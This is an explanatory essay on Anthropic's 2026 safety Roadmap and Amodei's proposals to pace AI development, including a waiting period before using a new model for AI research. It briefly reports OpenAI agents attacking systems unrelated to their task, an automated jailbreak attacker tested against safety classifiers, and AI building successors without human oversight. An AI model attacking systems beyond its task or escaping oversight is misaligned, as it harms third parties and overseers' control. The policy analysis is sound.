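His stated reason was the forecast that a country of geniuses might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He thought it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how such systems work. But he also wrote that he would bet strongly on a dependable scan for very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. The two standards aren't identical, since a tool could catch most problems in ordinary models and still fail on very advanced ones. Even so, Anthropic seems to have chosen 2027 because it might need the tool by then, rather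 than because research was likely to deliver it.

He used the same forecast to argue for controls on chip exports. If democracies were a year or two ahead of China, they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. He thought more interpretability research, transparency laws and export controls were good ideas anyway, so for him the forecast mostly made them more urgent.

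By October 2026, interpretability had become an important part of how Anthropic assessed its models, and every recent system card included evidence from it. This is real progress, but interpretability is still well short of reliably finding most problems. The Roadmap's dated goals don't include reaching that point by 2027.

### The Roadmap's goals and results

Anthropic calls the Roadmap a "forcing function", a public deadline that makes busy departments cooperate. All full-time employees can read the full version, and the public can read a redacted one. The company can change the goals but promises to try not to weaken them just because it failed to meet them. The table below gives their status on 19 October 2026, the date of the latest update.

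| Goal | Target date | Result | Reason Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April | It may one day face the world's best-resourced attackers |
| Report internally on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no follow-up goal | Detecting misuse |
| Test a small research environment under extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security | The same attackers |
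| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built | Attackers might alter a model after training |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Marked complete on 8 July | Managing risk across the industry |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired | Making existing checks more systematic |
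| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 | More sophisticated attackers |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open | People have already tried to use Claude for espionage |
| Reach an "eyes on everything" state | 1 January 2027 | Open | Theft, sabotage and manipulated training |
| Make many security improvements at once | 1 July 2027 | Open, and now broader | Security depends on its weakest link |
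| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open | Evaluators need deeper access |
| Propose policies on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open | Automated research could outrun safety measures |

The goal for finding jailbreaks has the clearest result. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company had only moderate confidence of meeting it. Anthropic then built an automated attacker and compared it with the people who had taken part in its bug bounties between April and September. It used the same eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of the classifiers that guard Claude. The automated attacker did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months.

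Anthropic judged the result itself, but a direct comparison on the same questions is fairly good evidence. The published comparison leaves out chemical weapons, which the original goal also covered. The result is also a warning, because a hostile group with a similar tool could search for jailbreaks just as quickly.

The outcome was less clear for the goal about Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic kept the public text up to date and assessed its models against it. It also checked a sample of training data for conflicts with the constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped checking routinely. It tested its alignment arguments on models that researchers had deliberately given bad tendencies, but less extensively than it had intended.

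On 19 October, eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. It still promises to publish any new constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it. The Roadmap has had no dated alignment goal since then, including when Anthropic determined three weeks later that it had met its most serious threshold.

Mowshowitz complained in February that these were public goals, not commitments. Williams and Freund were more positive, because the old RSP promised ASL-4 protections without defining them, whereas the Roadmap gives outsiders nearer-term steps to check, even though Anthropic chooses the steps and grades its own progress. The record supports their view, since outsiders can see that the company finished one difficult goal almost three months early, postponed another and gave up part of a third.

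### Which dates come from the forecast

The arrival of powerful AI is not among the reasons in the table. For example, Anthropic would want to investigate espionage automatically even if AI stopped improving. The proposal on pace does depend on an expectation about the future, but one about automated research. The other goals have dates mainly because any large project does.

The forecast affects the whole Roadmap. Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly reach the automated research threshold as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its goals by then. The May 2026 version of the Roadmap gives the same date. The web summary of the letter to OSTP also gave early 2027, but as the end of the period in which Anthropic expected powerful AI, while the Roadmap gives it as the earliest plausible date for reaching the threshold.

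The deadlines left almost no spare time. When Anthropic determined on 10 November that it had met the threshold, automated investigations and "eyes on everything" were not due until January, and the broad security improvements were not due until the following July. The work may still be ready in time, because the determination relied on models that Anthropic doesn't have yet.

Anthropic used the term "powerful AI" in a May 2026 note about postponing part of the project on extreme security so that staff could work on the broader improvements first. It also doubted that isolated networks, which have little or no connection to the outside world, were feasible within "the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed".

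An early date usually makes a safety measure more urgent, but here it counted against one, because a defence that takes five years to build is of little use if the danger arrives in two. However, a company that abandoned every slow project for this reason would regret it if the date slipped. Anthropic still finished the preliminary study, and by October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, so its doubts in May were apparently too strong, at least for that part of the work.

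### The recommendations as a guide to policy work

Anthropic describes the RSP's industry-wide recommendations as the "north star" for its own safety planning and public policy work. For each threshold, Anthropic works out what every developer would have to do to keep the risk low. It then tries to bring this about by setting an example, solving technical problems, working through industry groups and lobbying governments.

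Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by the strongest states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. One company can't impose this on the others, so Anthropic would like the outside bodies that judge such arguments to decide which developers must make them. It wants countries to align their standards so that they don't compete by weakening them. It also wants to spare small developers unnecessary work.

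Diplomacy could make the security problem easier. Under the recommendations, developers bound by a credible safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their models. If China and its companies joined, American developers could plan for weaker attackers. This assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that an agreement on AI safety would also restrain spying.

The Roadmap's first policy goal applied the same approach. Anthropic proposed a "regulatory ladder", on which rules become stricter as AI becomes more dangerous. The models of early 2026 would need transparency and basic oversight, more capable models would need stricter outside testing and better incident reporting, and the most advanced might need regulation similar to that of nuclear power or finance. A government could adopt the ladder without accepting any forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, because each step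 depends on what AI can do.

The RSP's thresholds explain only some of what Anthropic asks of governments. They support its recommendations on testing and laboratory security, but they give no reason to build 50 gigawatts of new power or use AI in the tax office.

### Lead time, unlisted dangers and the missing trigger

The best reason to plan for a general level of AI is that some safeguards take longer to build than the warning time tests provide. If a safeguard takes two years to build and tests detect a dangerous ability six months before a model fully has it, a company that waits for the tests will finish the safeguard eighteen months late. The 2023 RSP would have required Anthropic to stop training for those eighteen months. Since February 2026, Anthropic has had no general duty to stop, so it could run the model without the safeguard during that time. Dropping the automatic pause made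 starting early, and therefore forecasting well, more important.

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, worked backwards from "broadly superhuman AI" in a September 2024 post. He listed the main goals that a company like Anthropic would have to meet for the development of such AI to go well. Planning this way can identify research that no threshold yet requires.

A general picture also helps with dangers that nobody has listed. Version 2.2 of the RSP required a compelling case that Anthropic wasn't overlooking any threat that carried substantial risk. This is very hard to show because testers can only test for threats they have thought of. Axios quotes Amodei's view that the best way to understand the risks is to imagine a literal country of geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Someone who imagines this can ask what the country would want, whom it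 could persuade and what it could break into.

Hacking shows why this is useful. The RSP has no threshold for it, but anyone picturing millions of the world's best programmers would have put it near the top of a list of dangers. Version 2.2 also left out persuasion, because Anthropic didn't think it understood the danger well enough.

The "powerful AI" benchmark doesn't specify when to act, and Anthropic has given nobody the job of deciding when AI meets it. Employees who think the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) can report it anonymously, and an executive has to investigate. They have no equivalent process if they think powerful AI has arrived and the company is unprepared, because Anthropic has no rule that covers this situation.

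The thresholds share some of the benchmark's imprecision. Version 3.4 acknowledges that the company can't yet be highly specific in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises to make good arguments and then decides for itself what counts as one. The thresholds' advantage over the benchmark comes more from requiring named people to make a decision and publish their reasons than from precision.

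A general capability level can still work as a trigger if it is measurable and the response takes little effort. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft template for developers not yet at the forefront, starts with tests that require few resources and lists a general capability threshold before the thresholds for particular hazards. Similarly, Anthropic must already publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analyzed before, even if the model has crossed no new threshold.

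A false alarm under such a rule leads to some extra testing and writing, which is a small amount of work compared with the benefit of finding a danger that wasn't on the list. Anthropic could apply the same idea to powerful AI by choosing a measurable stand-in, such as a score on its own capability index, and promising to review its whole list of thresholds when a model reaches it.

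## From preparing for a level to limiting speed: the proposals of 2026

In January 2026, Dario Amodei was asking what governments should do about AI at a certain level. By September he was asking companies to approach that level more slowly, and by the end of November he wanted a law requiring them to wait before using a new model to build a better one. He still used the phrase "country of geniuses" to describe where AI was heading, but he based his proposed rules on other criteria.

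### January: limited rules until the evidence is stronger

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI, then imagines a national security adviser who learns that a country of geniuses has appeared. The adviser would have to ask whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could use its people as mercenaries, and whether a dictator or a company could use it to seize power. Even if the country were peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment, and its inventions might destabilize the world.

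Amodei expected a competent adviser to call this perhaps the most serious national security threat in a century, but he asked governments only for limited rules while people found out whether the evidence supported stronger ones. He saw "a decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be justified. That would require stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might work.

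The level of AI was therefore Amodei's reason for concern, but a specific danger would trigger tougher rules, much as in the RSP. Under this plan, lawmakers who wait for proof of imminent danger before they start drafting could easily finish too late. Amodei himself wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the full country of geniuses.

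In January, Amodei was already describing a feedback loop in which AI wrote much of Anthropic's code and so sped up work on the next model. He thought one generation of AI might build the next by itself within one to two years. But at the time he considered slowing down essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*.

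### June and July: compulsory tests and a call for pacing tools

By June, Amodei considered the evidence strong enough to ask for binding regulation. Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through their software. He had supported transparency laws before then because he feared that detailed rules written too early would burden companies and miss the real risks.

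Amodei now wanted qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in one of these areas. He compared this to how aviation regulators treat airplanes, but added that AI might one day look more like weaponizable nuclear material, which would call for tougher regulation.

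A regulator would use the size of a training run to choose which models to test, and would block those that pose a specific danger. Size is convenient for the regulator but a poor guide to a model's ability. Tenobrus, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power alone would not address.

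In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

### September: two reasons and three steps

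Amodei took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons were the acceleration in progress he had seen since the summer and the danger he saw in the OpenAI agents that had attacked systems unrelated to their task. Neither reason depends on AI having reached, or being about to reach, the level of a Nobel laureate.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, while training and technical progress continue. He likens pacing to "flattening the curve" and prefers it to a pause, which he thinks could leave the world in a worse position when progress resumed. He also complains that nobody has worked out what pacing would involve, so its supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver, and its opponents can attack rules that nobody has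 proposed.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a pause in giant AI experiments in a 2023 open letter. Amodei thinks this made little sense then because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. This is a fair answer for alignment research, but less so for work on laws and institutions, which could have used the extra years regardless of what the models could do.

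He proposed three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outsiders such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors.
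- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei expects legal obstacles to some of this, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so governments would have to help.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying. Amodei would keep the export controls on chips in the meantime.

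Only coordination among democracies directly limits the rate of progress. Embedded evaluators have no trigger because they are always present, but without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it was keeping to a limit.

Amodei cites bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent for the evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that supervisors influence banks only because serious government penalties back them up. This objection was strong in September, because Anthropic had given its evaluators access but they had no legal power. Amodei's November proposals partly address it.

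### November: five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlines a law based on five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*.

| Principle | When it applies | What follows | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | A company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally | The company assesses the risks and discloses serious incidents | A new model |
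| Testing and auditing | A company develops a frontier model | Government or licensed testers examine it, and the government can block its training, internal use or release | A specific danger |
| Embedded evaluators | A company works at the frontier | Outsiders with employee-like access check its safety practices | None, because the duty is permanent |
| Speed limit | A new model is significantly more capable | The company may not use it to improve future models for a set period | A step up in level, in order to control the rate |
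| Pacing the frontier | A model reaches a capability threshold | No training or deployment without matching gains in safety and security | A level of AI, relative to its safeguards |

The speed limit is the most novel of the five, and Parekh believes no other head of a leading AI company had proposed one. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. At the low end, AI companies have for years used models to write routine code or make calculations run faster on their chips. At the other extreme, which Amodei calls "full RSI", AI would build its successor, which would build another, with no human involved or able to follow the process. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it happen.

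Between these extremes, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During that time, the company could not use its new model to make future models more capable.

A fixed wait slows fast research proportionally more than slow research. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model. A 60-day wait adds at most a third to that, and probably less, because the staff can keep using the older model. If AI could build its own successor in 14 days, the same wait could stretch each round to 74 days, more than five times as long. (The building times are invented.) The rule would therefore have little effect on a company that still relies mostly on people, but it could greatly slow one that was close to full RSI.

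A regulator would have to check which models a company's researchers were using, and embedded evaluators could do that fairly easily. It would also need a way to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Otherwise a company could release many small improvements, each too minor to start the clock.

Under the fifth principle, Amodei discusses two ways to slow AI down. A government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he is open to both but more enthusiastic about blocking, because companies that solve their safety problems sooner can start again sooner, which gives them a reason to make their models safer.

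Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers the limit on computing power. He writes for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to determine which models are safe enough without disputed judgments, though he would still rather the government made those judgments than the companies.

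One difficulty with capping research computing is deciding what counts as research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They would exempt some safety work and some products for customers, so that a company could put its remaining computing power to good use. But any exemption gives the company a reason to relabel its work as exempt, so they would rather count some harmless projects by mistake than miss ones that speed up AI development.

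Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that most state laws could exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. These positions are evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, since a company trying to protect itself would normally ask for a single national rule and immunity for anyone who followed it.

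### What Anthropic did without a law

At the end of November Amodei described several delays at Anthropic. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks. It plans to use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic has therefore not published a capability level, rate of progress or particular danger that triggered the delay, and outsiders can't tell how much progress on security and alignment would be enough to end it.

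Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which it had found below the standard that more capable models require. This pause responds to a specific danger and follows the logic of the RSP, under which safeguards must be in place before a model can proceed. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. News reports sometimes confused the pause in releases with the delay in training. Johnson, for example, described the six weeks as a delay in releasing Anthropic's latest model, although they apply to training the next one.

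Anthropic is also trying out a short version of the proposed speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though its safety and security teams can use it straight away.

Anthropic made other changes that may outlast the delays. It moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, using its models for much of the searching.

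### How much time the delays buy

Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He argues that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead in six weeks.

Lifland measured the delay differently, by how much later dangerous AI would arrive. His group's model gave a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. On this estimate, Anthropic makes up more than nine-tenths of the 42 days because it has not stopped its other research. While the training run waits, researchers keep finding better methods, which the run can use when it starts.

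Both figures can be right, since a delay can be expensive for Anthropic and still barely postpone the danger. The six weeks may also do more good than Lifland's estimate suggests if the company uses them well. For example, better protection for the model weights would be useful even if dangerous AI arrived no later.

Lifland thinks waiting periods would do more. He estimated their effect on two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The second is close to what Anthropic means by powerful AI.

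| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up while AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The figures for the longer wait are also based on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland supports the idea and values Anthropic's trial as practice, but he wants a longer wait.

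The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in September he interpreted Amodei as suggesting a speed of about 50. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the 50 to 85 and repeated that the driver needs to stop. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full RSI from AI at a critical level, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland's estimates are even lower, probably because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

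Amodei describes the 14 days only as "a first small step". A company that waits alone loses that time to its competitors, while a law would make every company wait equally long. That is a reason for the voluntary period to be shorter than the legal one, but it doesn't explain why it should be two weeks.

### Measuring capability for a speed limit

A law that slows AI down when it becomes significantly more capable needs a measure of capability. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options.

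Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on material from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

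Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and promise not to cross each one until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Like the powerful AI benchmark, each limit would be a level of AI, but a company could measure it as a number without having to judge whether a system matches Nobel laureates.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. He is more doubtful about using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good attempts at tasks such as writing code or solving science problems.

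Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated them as equally capable. It would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. And companies could use the time spent below the limit to look for better training methods, which is also why Anthropic's six-week delay is worth so little in Lifland's model.

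Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies could also cheat by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text, and so look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing and could be one part of a good system. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't show what a model can do. A regulator might know that perplexity had fallen by 10 percent without knowing whether the model could now help with a biological weapon.

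Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A single number seems unlikely to be enough for that. Lorica would give at least as much weight to AI's share of the work of developing new models, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

### Stopping, China and the share sale

The most fundamental objection is that slowing down is not enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

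Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he values its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's figures lend some support to Lifland's argument. In September he hoped that slowing down would give alignment research an extra year or two. In November he put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. That much delay would use up the lead and more, unless export controls lengthened it or China slowed down too. Amodei's plan puts global coordination last, but he may need it sooner.

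Anthropic had earlier argued that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that was missing. Amodei now hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's example, and says they have often done so when job candidates said they had chosen Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. Mowshowitz likes this effect but doubts that it justifies racing, since a leading company also pushes others to build dangerous AI sooner. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that setting an example still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

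The best evidence for Amodei's view is probably Pachocki's decision to publish OpenAI's figures. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, and linked to Amodei's September essay when explaining why shared safety measures were urgent. OpenAI also echoed the call for guardrails after the November essay, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, but it gave up much less by doing so.

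Critics find the warnings hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf remarked in September that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay the share sale. Anthropic held the sale in November, soon after telling investors in its prospectus that it had met its automated research threshold. Eleven days after the sale, Amodei asked for a law against the extreme form of automated research.

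The two documents are consistent, because the prospectus describes AI speeding up research that people still direct, while Amodei wants to prevent research that nobody directs. But the acceleration is also a commercial advantage, and Anthropic chose to use it to raise money before announcing any delay. According to Nolan, the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors did not expect Anthropic to lose its position over a six-week delay, although a single morning's trading is weak evidence.

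Opposition had also grown among people who had once considered the company an ally. Days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

### The response in Washington

President Trump dismissed the September warnings, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had quickly agreed with Amodei.

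The administration has since moved closer to parts of his plan. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither limits the speed of AI development.

A speed limit would need a new law. Amodei suggested that Congress could authorize the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to decide when a pause is warranted. The next Congress may be more receptive, since Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has said that AI regulation will be a top priority for his party's new majority.
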